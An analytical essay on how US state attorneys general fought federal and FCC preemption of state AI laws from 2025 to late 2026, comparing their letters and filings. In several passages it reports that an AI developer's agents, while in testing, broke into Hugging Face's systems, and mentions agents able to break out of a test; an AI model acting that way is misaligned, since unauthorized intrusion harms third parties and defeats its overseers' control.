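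Bonta argued that regulation need not drive AI companies away. He wrote that California had passed the country's first comprehensive privacy law and was home to 32 of the 50 top AI companies. The privacy law was years old, so this is reasonable evidence about its effect, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of the frontier AI law, which was two months old and had not yet taken effect.

The most important sentence in his letter comes near the end, where Bonta wrote that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further where they needed to. Most of the argument in 2025 was about whether Congress should block state laws, but Bonta was already considering what should happen to those laws if Congress passed its own rules. The attorneys general addressed that situation in September 2026.

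### The November 2025 letter

Four days later Bonta joined the coalition letter, led by the attorneys general of New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire. Kelley Drye describes it as a short follow-up to the May letter. The signers had no moratorium text to criticise, so they asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill, as JURIST quotes them, and wrote mostly about the harm AI was already doing.

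They gave three main examples. Criminals were using AI to improve "grandparent scams", in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble and asks for money. Chatbots were feeding some users' delusions. Other chatbots were having inappropriate conversations with children, and in the worst cases encouraging children and adults to harm themselves, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025). The best-known case by then was a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, had sued the company, and that summer she had campaigned against the moratorium.

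These examples were well chosen for a bipartisan coalition, because hardly anyone in Congress wants to be seen defending a chatbot that tells a child to commit suicide. They were also a better response than statistics to the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a parent whose child has been harmed is unlikely to care that the company has 50 sets of rules to follow.

The signers then argued that broad preemption would stop states from responding quickly to new risks. They wanted to keep passing "narrowly tailored" laws on problems such as deepfakes, to supplement their longstanding laws against unfair and deceptive practices. They wrote that because Congress had not set national standards, rushing to block the states "risks disastrous consequences for our communities", as quoted in Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress*.

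There is good evidence that states move faster than Congress. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 alone, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Attorneys general in Washington and Idaho object to latest attempt*. That number worries companies, even though most bills never become law. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It requires internet platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The act shows that Congress can address a specific harm when both parties agree, though several states already had laws on such images.

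Idaho's Raúl Labrador, a Republican, gave a more concrete example, his state's ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, under which it had already won a felony conviction. This is a good reason to let states pass AI laws, but it's a weaker argument against a moratorium like the House's, which would have exempted criminal penalties. The civil laws on the signers' list, such as those on rent-setting and disclosure, were more at risk. It was unclear whether Scalise's version would have had the same exemption.

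The attorneys general ended by writing that, if Congress was serious about AI, the states looked forward to working with it on "a substantive effort". They predicted that AI would cause "tidal waves" in public safety, national security, the economy and health. The National Association of Attorneys General summarised the request as one for "thoughtful federal regulation", and Jackson's office said the signers wanted "meaningful federal standards". None of them explained what those standards should contain or which agency should enforce them.

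The attorneys general may have found it difficult to be more specific. When Labrador signed, he said he would "never support" federal limits on how a state protects its citizens, as long as the state follows the Constitution. New York's Letitia James also said that every state should be able to enforce its own AI rules, but her state was more likely than his to welcome strict federal rules. They could both sign a letter against a moratorium without agreeing on what a federal law should require.

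### The outcome in December 2025

On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, but that its supporters were looking at other places because "there's still an interest". Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) took this as a sign that the technology companies had failed to persuade lawmakers. Negotiators released the final text on 7 December without a moratorium. As in the summer, the attorneys general were on the winning side, along with Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors.

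Trump announced the next day that he would sign an executive order to create "one rulebook" for AI. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) that the power to preempt belongs to Congress and that no executive order can change that. Trump signed the order later that month, directing officials to evaluate which state laws were too onerous for AI developers. The order would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and states' own purchases of AI. The dispute then turned to what a federal agency could do without Congress, and attorneys general filed their first objection with the FCC on 17 December.

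## Why did attorneys general tell the FCC that it cannot override state AI laws?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies. In September 2025 it asked whether state AI laws were hindering the country's communications networks and how it might preempt those laws. In filings on 17 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, attorneys general replied that Congress had never given the FCC the power to preempt them.

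### How a telecommunications regulator came to the question

In July 2025 the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that the FCC evaluate whether state AI regulations interfered with the agency's work. On 30 September the commissioners voted unanimously to publish two documents that addressed this recommendation, as Bonner and Tate reported in *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). Both documents were mostly about the permits and fees that states and cities require before a company can lay cable or put up an antenna.

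The document on wireline networks, which run on cables, is the FCC's *Build America* (2025). It is a notice of inquiry, which an agency uses to gather information before it proposes rules. AI comes up in one sentence of paragraph 53, where the FCC asked whether laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications services. This question could threaten state AI laws because, in paragraph 56, the FCC claimed the power to declare, on its own initiative, that a whole category of state laws violates the Communications Act.

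The wireless document was a notice of proposed rulemaking, which can lead to binding rules. In paragraphs 75 to 78, which the Federal Register (2025) published without their numbers, the FCC wrote that mobile operators use AI to manage their networks and face "a complex landscape" of state and local AI regulation. It asked the public for examples of laws that limited this use and for "legal theories" on how it could preempt them.

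Commissioner Anna Gomez voted for both documents but had doubts about the AI questions. According to Regulatory Oversight, she called the FCC's authority over state AI laws "dubious at best" and warned her colleagues against trying to "fulfill a failed congressional effort", meaning the moratorium that the Senate had removed in July.

### Section 253 and the industry's case

The FCC relied mainly on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to end local telephone monopolies. Section 253(a) expressly preempts any state or local legal requirement that would "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. The FCC has used it against exclusive franchises, rules that protected rural telephone companies from competitors, and duplicate fees for using public streets.

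Section 253 lets states keep requirements that are necessary to protect public safety or consumers' rights, provided that the requirements treat competitors equally. States may also manage their streets and charge companies fairly for using them. The FCC may preempt a particular law under Section 253(d) only to "the extent necessary" to correct the violation.

Few state laws prohibit telephone service outright, so most disputes are about what counts as "the effect of prohibiting" it. Since 1997 the FCC has held that a law has this effect if it "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete. In 2018 it applied that test to fees and delays companies faced when installing small mobile antennas. A federal appeals court upheld most of that decision in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020).

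INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for competitive communications providers, made the fullest case for applying the same test to AI laws. Its members are developing AI tools to detect scam calls, route emergency calls and turn text into speech for people with disabilities. INCOMPAS argued that a state law restricting such tools could make telephone service worse or more expensive, and so materially inhibit it. It added that the same fibre often carries both telephone calls and AI traffic, and that the FCC already applies Section 253 to shared infrastructure. It called the preemption it wanted "targeted" because the FCC would not be regulating AI models in general.

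In principle this is a good argument. If a state banned AI from call routing, and a company could not run a modern network without it, the FCC would have strong grounds to step in. But INCOMPAS did not identify a law like this. One of its examples was a Texas statute that set up a council to review the use of AI, which doesn't stop a telephone company from doing anything. Another was New York City's requirement that employers audit their AI hiring tools, which affects telephone companies only as it affects other employers.

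Its best example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required documentation for "high-risk" AI systems. INCOMPAS argued that the definition was broad enough to include a carrier's fraud-detection system. However, the Act excluded networking technology, robocall filters and most anti-fraud tools, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. Most of the tools INCOMPAS wanted to protect would therefore have been exempt.

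INCOMPAS also worried that cities might refuse permits for fibre or data centres until the builder had passed an AI safety review. Such a rule would fit Section 253 much better, because it would directly delay construction. But INCOMPAS presented it as a risk, repeatedly adding "if enacted", and asked the FCC to collect real examples.

In its wireline comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FCC to go further and preempt "sweeping" state laws such as Colorado's (Crenshaw, 2025). It argued that a patchwork of state laws would raise costs and discourage investment in broadband. It also cited an estimate that Colorado's Act would cost the state $5.5 billion in economic output from AI development in 2030, and another $7 billion from its effect on businesses that use AI. If those figures are right, Colorado had a good reason to change its law, but they cover the whole state economy, and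 Section 253 does not let the FCC preempt a law just because it is expensive. The Chamber's wireless comments a month later repeated the estimate and still named no company that the Act would stop from offering telephone service (Crenshaw, 2025).

CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, called for a national approach to AI in its submission on the AI Action Plan (CTIA, 2025). It later told the FCC that bills before state legislatures could create a patchwork of conflicting rules for AI and broadband, according to Telecompetitor's *Local AI regulation enters into debate over reducing barriers to wireless infrastructure*. But Section 253 applies to legal requirements, and a bill doesn't become a legal requirement until it passes.

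Associations of cities and counties replied that AI laws covering banks, hospitals and shops do not become telecommunications regulations "merely because telecommunications providers also use AI". This is mostly right but a little too broad, because Section 253(a) covers any state legal requirement that has the effect of prohibiting an entity from providing telecommunications service. A general AI law could therefore violate it, but anyone challenging the law would have to show that it had this effect.

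### What Trump told federal agencies to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, six days before replies were due in the wireline inquiry. He directed the US attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

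Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. As National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025) explains, the department also had to announce that states with such laws could not receive "non-deployment" funds, the federal broadband programme's money for purposes other than building networks. Cruz had tried to attach a similar condition to broadband money that summer. Trump's version applied only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

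Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that the FCC's task was to look into a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state rules. This went much further than the FCC's September questions, which were about laws that hampered telephone companies. A disclosure standard for AI models could displace what California and New York require of developers such as OpenAI. Those developers do not provide telephone service, so it is hard to see how Section 253 would help the FCC preempt those requirements.

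Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, in what would have been his 51st lawsuit against the administration. He also led the first of the two filings that attorneys general made with the FCC.

### Telecommunications and information services

Weiser and 22 other attorneys general signed the December filing, *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025). They started from the term "telecommunications service" in Section 253(a). Under the Communications Act, telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content", as in a telephone call. An information service, by contrast, lets people generate, store, process or retrieve information through telecommunications.

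The attorneys general called AI "a classic information service". A chatbot composes an answer, and a shopping site uses AI to rank products, so both do more than carry a message unchanged. The attorneys general also quoted an appeals court, which wrote in 2025 that "everyone agrees" websites such as Amazon and Facebook offer information services. Even very strict state regulation of chatbots therefore would not prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service.

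They then relied on *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites, and had tried to bar states from adopting their own. The repeal classified broadband as an information service, which took away most of the FCC's power to regulate it. A federal appeals court let the repeal stand but struck down the ban on state rules, reasoning that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

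The FCC has no general power to write safety rules for chatbots, so under *Mozilla* it can't stop California from writing them. This is a strong argument against the disclosure standard that Trump wanted, and against any attempt to use the FCC to override frontier AI laws.

This argument is a weaker answer to INCOMPAS. A telephone company that uses AI to route calls is still selling telephone calls. The FCC regulates those calls, and Congress wrote the preemption clause that protects them. The attorneys general replied that the industry was confusing "the mere use of software" with providing a telecommunications service. That is fair for a customer service chatbot, but call routing is much closer to the service itself. A state that banned AI from call routing could not easily claim that it was only regulating software.

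For cases like that, the attorneys general had a better argument, which was that the FCC lacked evidence. They cited a 2008 appeals court decision, *Sprint v. County of San Diego*, which held that a local rule must actually or effectively prohibit service to be preempted, and that the mere possibility of prohibition is not enough. The FCC had not named any AI law that did this, and the industry's examples did not show one either. The attorneys general added that a ruling without such evidence would be "arbitrary and capricious", which is a ground for a court to strike down an agency's decision.

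INCOMPAS also suggested that where Section 253 did not apply, the FCC could use its power to take steps "reasonably ancillary" to its other duties. But it accepted that the FCC would have to tie each step to a specific duty in the statute. The duties INCOMPAS listed, such as making telephone service available everywhere and keeping charges reasonable, have little to do with how a company trains or tests an AI model.

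### Would Congress have given the FCC this power?

The attorneys general next argued that, even if Section 253 were unclear, courts should not read it to let the FCC override state AI laws. They cited *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let Missouri keep a mandatory retirement age for its judges. The Court said that if Congress wants to change the usual balance between federal and state power, it must make that intention "unmistakably clear."

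*Gregory* was about how a state chooses its own judges, so it does not obviously protect a state law that tells private companies what to disclose. The attorneys general also cited *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), which is closer because it was about Section 253 itself. Missouri had forbidden its cities to offer telecommunications services. The cities argued that Section 253 protects the ability of "any entity" to do so, but the Supreme Court ruled for the state. It called for "great skepticism" toward federal laws that interfere with how states run their own governments. The ruling helps the attorneys general show that the Court will not read Section 253 as broadly as its words permit, but it too concerned a state's control over its own institutions.

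They also cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to block a federal rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. If the FCC used a 1996 clause about telephone competition to declare state AI laws in general unenforceable, a court could well rule the same way. The doctrine would be less useful against an FCC ruling that overrode only, say, a state ban on AI in robocall filters, since few people would call that a major question.

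In *City of Portland*, the judges deferred in part to the FCC's reading of Section 253. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, which also helps the states because judges must now decide for themselves what the section means. INCOMPAS acknowledged the change but argued that the plain wording leads to the same result. That may be true of fees for putting up antennas, but it's doubtful for AI laws, which Congress didn't have in mind when it wrote the section.

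### The missing definition and the lawyer's invented citations

Neither the FCC nor the supporters of preemption had defined AI. The attorneys general pointed out that the term could cover software that recommends films, forecasts demand for breakfast cereal, drives cars or helps doctors make a diagnosis. Without a definition, they wrote, the FCC could not claim power over state AI laws "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy".

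The attorneys general gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to write a brief that cites nonexistent cases, then files it electronically. State courts discipline lawyers for this. The attorneys general argued that if the FCC could preempt state oversight of everything that involves AI, it could stop a court from disciplining that lawyer.

The FCC had not proposed this, and punishing a lawyer does not make it harder to provide telephone service. Even on INCOMPAS's reading, Section 253 would not stop the court from doing so. But the example shows that paragraph 53 was badly worded, because a rule against filing AI-written briefs without checking them is literally a law meant to "limit uses of AI".

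The attorneys general also used the example to introduce their argument from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Running state courts is one of the clearest examples of such a power. They were less convincing when they extended the argument to consumer protection. They wrote that letting a company defend itself against a consumer protection suit by saying it had used AI would be a significant intrusion. It would be, but Congress can intrude in this way when it regulates interstate business, as the airline cases show. The Tenth Amendment therefore works better as an argument for reading Section 253 narrowly than as a limit on what Congress could do with a new law.

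The attorneys general listed mostly the same kinds of state law that the May 2025 letter had defended, and wrote that none of them was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks. Even if the laws did limit networks, the exception in Section 253(b) for consumer protection laws might save many of them from preemption. The attorneys general did not want to depend on that exception, because each state would have to prove that its law was necessary, and some of their reasons for regulating AI might fall outside it.

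The attorneys general also objected on procedural grounds. Federal agencies must tell the public what they are proposing so that people can comment on it. The attorneys general argued that nobody could comment usefully when the FCC had not defined AI, named the laws it might preempt or identified any harm those laws had done. This objection was somewhat early for the wireline inquiry, since an inquiry is meant to gather such information. But the FCC had claimed that it could issue a ruling on its own initiative, so the states had reason not to wait.

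### What the January filing added

The second filing, *Reply Comments of the States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawai'i, Illinois* (2026), has 19 signers and repeats most of the first. The main addition is about Section 332(c)(7), which the FCC had cited alongside Section 253 in the wireless rulemaking. Section 332(c)(7) limits what state and local governments can do about the "placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities. For example, a city may not use its planning rules to keep out mobile service altogether.

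The attorneys general argued that Section 332(c)(7) covers only where and how companies build masts and antennas, so using it against AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful". This may be their easiest argument to accept, because a law about deepfakes or chatbots has nothing to do with where an antenna goes. The section might apply if a city refused permission for an antenna because the operator used AI, but the FCC had not pointed to a city that had done this.

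They also mocked the FCC for asking the public to supply legal theories, calling this an attempt to "crowdsource legal authority". Agencies often invite comment on their legal powers, so the request proves less than the attorneys general claimed. Still, the FCC had set out its legal reasoning in some detail when it discussed permits and fees in the wireline inquiry, but it offered none on AI.

The objection about notice was stronger this time because the FCC could go straight from the wireless proposal to final rules.

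Privacy and civil liberties groups also argued that Congress had not given the FCC power over state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made this argument in comments filed with two other groups in the wireline inquiry and in its own comments in the wireless rulemaking, according to EPIC (2026).

### Leaving the decision to Congress

In both filings, the attorneys general asked the FCC to "stand down" and let Congress decide "what, if any" preemption of state AI law is appropriate. They did not say that Congress should never preempt state AI laws. This made sense as legal strategy because much of their case depended on Congress not having spoken clearly, and it would have been awkward to argue in the same filing that Congress had no power to do so. The words "if any" also left them free to oppose preemption in Congress, as most of them had done three weeks earlier in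 the November 2025 letter.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta was less accommodating in public. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), he said he opposed "any effort to block states" from making and enforcing sensible AI rules. He still signed both filings. In September 2026, he and his colleagues told Congress that it should not preempt state AI laws.

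INCOMPAS was closer to the attorneys general on this point than one might expect. It argued that the FCC already had enough authority, but that if the FCC disagreed, it should ask Congress for clear power to preempt AI rules that burden network construction.

### The FCC proceedings and the executive order in late 2026

In June 2026 the FCC (2026) turned the wireline inquiry into proposed rules against excessive permit delays, fees and "other barriers". Under the plan, the FCC would presume that a state or city had effectively prohibited service if it took more than four months to act on an application (Law360, *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*). Companies and local governments were still arguing over the deadlines and fee limits in September (Neenan, *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting*, 2026).

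The FCC has also acted on the question it asked just before the one about AI in paragraph 53, which was whether states were forcing companies to keep old telephone services running. In March the FCC (2026) announced that such state requirements conflict with federal law once it has let the company end the service. By late October it was considering an order to preempt California's rules on retiring copper telephone lines, as AT&T had asked, according to Neenan in *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (2026). Rules about which network a telephone company must run are much closer to the FCC's usual work than rules about chatbots.

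Neither the wireline nor the wireless proceeding appears to have produced a ruling against state AI laws. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts to override those laws over the past year as the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement from another agency. It did not list any action by the FCC. The FCC may have found permits more urgent or its own authority too doubtful, so the apparent lack of a ruling does not show that the attorneys general persuaded it. The "other barriers" in the wireline proposal may also allow the FCC to return to AI later.

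The other agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on a policy statement. Under that statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind a court, but a company sued by a state could cite it.

Trump's order may have had more influence in Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's AI Act. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but they can't explain the whole retreat, because Colorado had already postponed the Act in August 2025, before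 Trump signed the order.

By the end of November 2026, no court had decided whether the Justice Department's or the FTC's theory of preemption was right. Until one does, a state legislature that expects a federal lawsuit, or fears losing broadband money, may weaken an AI law that a court would have upheld.

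## How does the September 2026 demand differ from the earlier ones?

In 2025 and January 2026, the attorneys general objected to plans by House Republicans, the FCC and Steve Scalise to override state AI laws. In September 2026, they made their own proposal, for a federal law on frontier AI, on the condition that it not override state law.

| | May 2025 letter | November 2025 letter | FCC comments (December 2025 and January 2026) | September 2026 letter |
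|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Congressional leaders | Congressional leaders | The FCC | Congressional leaders |
| What prompted it | A House committee's vote for a ten-year moratorium | Scalise's attempt to put preemption in the defense bill | The FCC's questions about preempting state AI laws | The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving AI agents |
| What it opposes | The moratorium | Any AI moratorium in the defense bill | An FCC ruling against state AI laws | Unchecked AI development, and preemption in any federal AI law |
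| What it asks for | Removal of the moratorium | No moratorium, and federal regulation worked out with the states | That the FCC stand down | Federal safety testing, incident response, independent safety leadership and international cooperation |
| Harms named | Explicit and deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting, spam calls | Scams, delusions, chatbots that encourage self-harm | Deepfakes, scams, rent-setting, invented court citations | Break-ins by AI agents, threats to finance, infrastructure and national security, superintelligence |
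| Position on preemption | Against a ban that puts no federal rules in place | Against broad preemption | Congress should decide what preemption, if any, is appropriate | No federal AI law may preempt state law |
| Position on state enforcement | States keep enforcing their own laws | States keep enforcing their laws and passing new ones | States keep enforcing their own laws | States keep their own laws and also enforce the federal rules |

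### From blocking a bill to asking for one

In 2025 the attorneys general could get what they wanted by persuading Congress to leave the moratorium on state AI laws out of a bill. The Senate struck it from the budget bill, negotiators kept it out of the defense bill, and state laws stayed as they were. In September 2026 the attorneys general needed Congress to pass legislation. If Congress passes nothing, the states keep their laws, but there will be no federal safety testing and no federal investigation of the next attack like the Hugging Face one.

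The September 2026 demand weakens the attorneys general's bargaining position on preemption. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium had little to offer them in return for giving up state law. Now a senator who wants to preempt state AI laws can offer the testing rules that the attorneys general say the country urgently needs.

It is unclear how firmly the attorneys general would oppose a federal law that preempted state AI laws. According to the Illinois Attorney General, any regulatory scheme that Congress considers "must include" all five of the coalition's demands. But one demand is international cooperation, which Congress cannot deliver alone. The signers would be unlikely to reject a good testing law because it came without a Chinese agreement to slow down, so the word "must" doesn't show that they would reject one because it preempted state laws. Minnesota's Keith Ellison gave a clearer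 sign of his own view by singling out state law in the subheading of his release. Colorado's Phil Weiser might be more flexible, since he told Congress in 2025 that the best federal framework would preempt state authority "in most areas".

### The harms are less local

Most of the harms described in the 2025 letters happen to a particular person in a particular state. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to take a grandmother's savings in Raleigh, she can complain to North Carolina's attorney general, who can sue under North Carolina law. Examples like this support state law directly, because the state is already handling the problem.

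The main example in September 2026 was the Hugging Face attack, in which an AI developer's agents broke into another company's systems. Vermont's attorney general could worry about the attack even if nobody in Vermont lost anything. Preventing a repeat requires a rule that applies inside the lab while it is still testing the model, and one good federal rule could do that nationwide. The attack is therefore better evidence for federal regulation than for keeping state law.

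The attorneys general also relied more heavily on national security. In May 2025 they had conceded that some national security issues raised by AI are "uniquely federal". In September 2026 they cited the threat to national security as one of their main reasons for wanting a federal law, but still insisted that it preserve state law. These positions are compatible, since a state law that makes a developer report an accident doesn't limit what the federal government can do. But the more the attorneys general describe frontier AI as a national security problem, the easier it is for AI companies to argue that only the federal government should regulate them.

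### Why the 2025 argument is no longer enough

In May 2025 the attorneys general objected that the moratorium would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Once Congress passes its own rules, they can't rely on that argument alone.

The attorneys general can reuse their old argument against any preemption clause that covers more than the federal rules do. Suppose Congress required safety tests for frontier models and also barred states from regulating AI. The federal tests might be a fair replacement for California's frontier AI law, but they would not protect a tenant whose landlord uses an algorithm to set the rent, because rent-setting software need not involve a frontier model. For that tenant, Congress would have removed a state rule and put nothing in its place, as it would have in 2025.

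The attorneys general need a new argument against preemption where federal and state rules would cover the same subject. Such overlap was unlikely in May 2025, when none of the three state frontier laws had been enacted. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The attorneys general were asking Congress to legislate on much the same subjects. If Congress legislated well, a developer could reasonably ask what the state laws still added.

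One possible answer is that a federal statute is hard to amend, so a state legislature may be able to deal with a new danger years before Congress does. The attorneys general had already made this argument about speed in November 2025. According to State AG Report's summary, they told Congress that the risks of AI call for both "agile state-level action" and thoughtful federal regulation. The argument about speed still applies after Congress has acted, unlike the argument about a gap.

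But the speed argument mainly supports letting states pass new laws. It is a weaker reason to keep an old law that a federal rule duplicates. It would also be weaker if Congress granted the coalition's other demands. The attorneys general want federal investigators to publish their findings after each incident so that the industry can, in the Illinois Attorney General's words, "rapidly evolve in response". If the federal system worked this well, states would have less need to legislate quickly.

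Another answer, and the one closest to the September 2026 letter, is that the states add enforcement capacity. In a passage that ABC News quotes, the attorneys general wrote that although they were already using state law against frontier labs, federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters". This suggests that a federal regulator would try to prevent accidents while the states pursued companies that had broken the law.

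There is good evidence that states can enforce both their own laws and federal law. In their December 2025 filing with the FCC, Arizona, California and other states cited a case that attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023 over its social media services. The attorneys general sued under both state consumer protection laws and the federal statute on children's online privacy, which lets them enforce it. They now want the same two powers over AI. By November 2026 Meta had agreed to a $17 billion multistate settlement that requires it to limit how long and how late under-18s can use Facebook and Instagram.

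However, limited federal enforcement capacity justifies only part of the demand. If one federal agency can't bring enough cases, Congress could let state attorneys general sue under the federal rules, and it could also leave states' general consumer protection laws in place. Neither step requires New York to keep its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Distrust of the federal government would justify the whole demand. A federal agency can weaken its rules after Congress has passed the law, for example by setting a safety benchmark that every model passes. Concurrent enforcement would not help then, because attorneys general would be enforcing the weakened rule, but a separate state law would still apply.

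This is probably the best reason for the demand, and some signers clearly feel the distrust. Connecticut's William Tong called President Trump "worse than useless", though he did so in his own statement. The coalition directed its complaint about bad incentives at the AI labs. Its members would have found it awkward to tell Congress in the same letter that the federal government must take charge of AI safety and that it couldn't be trusted to do so. The coalition also included Republicans, which gave it a reason to leave the president out of the letter.

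The Illinois Attorney General's summary of the letter lists the prohibition on preemption without an argument for it. Some signers gave their own reasons. Oregon's Dan Rayfield argued that states can act faster, telling Congress not to tie the hands of states that are "ready to act". Michigan's Dana Nessel wanted states to "retain the ability to protect their residents", according to The Alpena News. Her reason was a good reply to a moratorium, but it doesn't explain why residents would need state protection as well as a strong federal law.

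### The contrast with the FCC comments

The December 2025 FCC comments look more open to preemption than the September 2026 letter. In December the attorneys general wanted Congress to decide "what, if any" preemption of state AI law was appropriate, but in September they told Congress that none was. Of the 23 offices behind the December comments, 21 also signed the September letter.

The attorneys general may not have changed their minds. To stop the FCC, they only had to say that the decision belonged to Congress, but when they wrote to Congress, they had to say what the decision should be.

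The December filing also makes an argument for state law that would still partly apply if Congress passed a federal statute. Arizona, California and other states described states as "laboratories", citing a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, and quoted FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez, who had called them "important test labs" for handling emerging technologies. If several states try different rules for chatbots, Congress can see which of them work. Opponents of state AI laws could reply that states should stop experimenting once Congress has picked the best rule. Whether that is right depends on how quickly the technology changes. A rule that worked for the chatbots of 2025 may not work for agents that can break out of a test, and there may be no final result for Congress to adopt.

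A footnote in the filing suggests what the attorneys general then had in mind for Congress. They cited a June 2023 comment as "one proposed approach" right after the words about "what, if any" preemption is appropriate.

### The 2023 comment on high-risk AI

State attorneys general had sent that comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. The NTIA was gathering views on how to hold AI systems accountable. ChatGPT had been public for about six months, and the three state frontier laws did not yet exist. The attorneys general proposed federal rules for high-risk AI that they would enforce alongside the federal government.

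The demand that states enforce federal AI rules is at least three years older than the September 2026 letter. But Congress could have granted it and still displaced most state AI statutes, much as it did with state laws on commercial email in 2003. If the attorneys general meant the 2023 comment as a model for Congress in December 2025, they were pointing to an approach that allows a good deal of preemption.

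Another difference is that the 2023 proposal was about "high-risk" AI, not frontier AI. Laws on high-risk AI usually depend on what a system is used for, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, while laws on frontier AI depend on how capable the model is. Even a simple formula can be high-risk if it is used to reject job applicants. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face, and nobody was using them to make decisions about loans or jobs, so a law that covered only high-risk uses might have missed them. In September 2026, the attorneys general were therefore asking for federal regulation that their 2023 proposal may not have provided.

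### The letters on children's online safety

The attorneys general had already demanded both federal rules and the survival of state law in another field, children's online safety. In February 2026 Congress was considering two versions of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill to make social media and gaming platforms safer for minors. *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (Tennessee Attorney General, 2026) describes the House version as containing "expansive preemption language". Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress supporting the Senate version and opposing the House one. According to the list in NAAG (2026), 22 of the 26 offices that signed the September 2026 letter had also signed this one.

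This letter is a closer precedent for the September 2026 letter than either of the 2025 letters on AI. The House bill had federal rules of its own, so the attorneys general could not simply object that Congress was leaving children with no protection. They argued that its preemption clause could undermine existing and future state laws. They also repeated the argument about speed, saying the clause would make it harder for states to respond to online harms. Finally, they objected over the duty of care, an obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors.

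In May, 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, another bill that combined federal rules with limits on state law. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond encourages Congress to support stronger online protections for children* (2026) lists the state laws that the attorneys general expected the bill to preempt, including those on social media, obscenity, gaming platforms and AI chatbots. They wanted Congress to pass a bill with "meaningful safety requirements" instead. So a much larger coalition had told Congress four months before the September letter that federal rules did not justify overriding state laws on at least one kind of AI.

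The two letters also give some idea of how the attorneys general would respond to an offer of federal AI rules in return for preemption, since they twice refused federal rules for children on those terms. But the choice was easy, because they thought those rules were too weak and they preferred a bill in the Senate. Neither letter shows what they would do if a bill combined strong rules with broad preemption and no better bill was available, which could well happen with frontier AI.

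In November 2026, about six weeks after the letter on frontier AI, 45 attorneys general again asked Congress to pass the Senate version of KOSA, according to NAAG's *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online* (2026). The bill would set minimum safety standards for platforms and let states enact and enforce their own laws. The subheading of the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026) emphasizes that the bill "allows states to continue critical work to protect children".

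This time the attorneys general explained well why they wanted both a federal law and state laws. They had just won the $17 billion settlement from Meta, so Congress might have wondered why they still needed a federal law. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress to Pass Kids Online* (2026) explains that a settlement binds one company and eventually expires, whereas a federal duty of care would bind every social media and gaming platform and would last. They also wanted to keep state law so that states could add protections against "emerging online harms".

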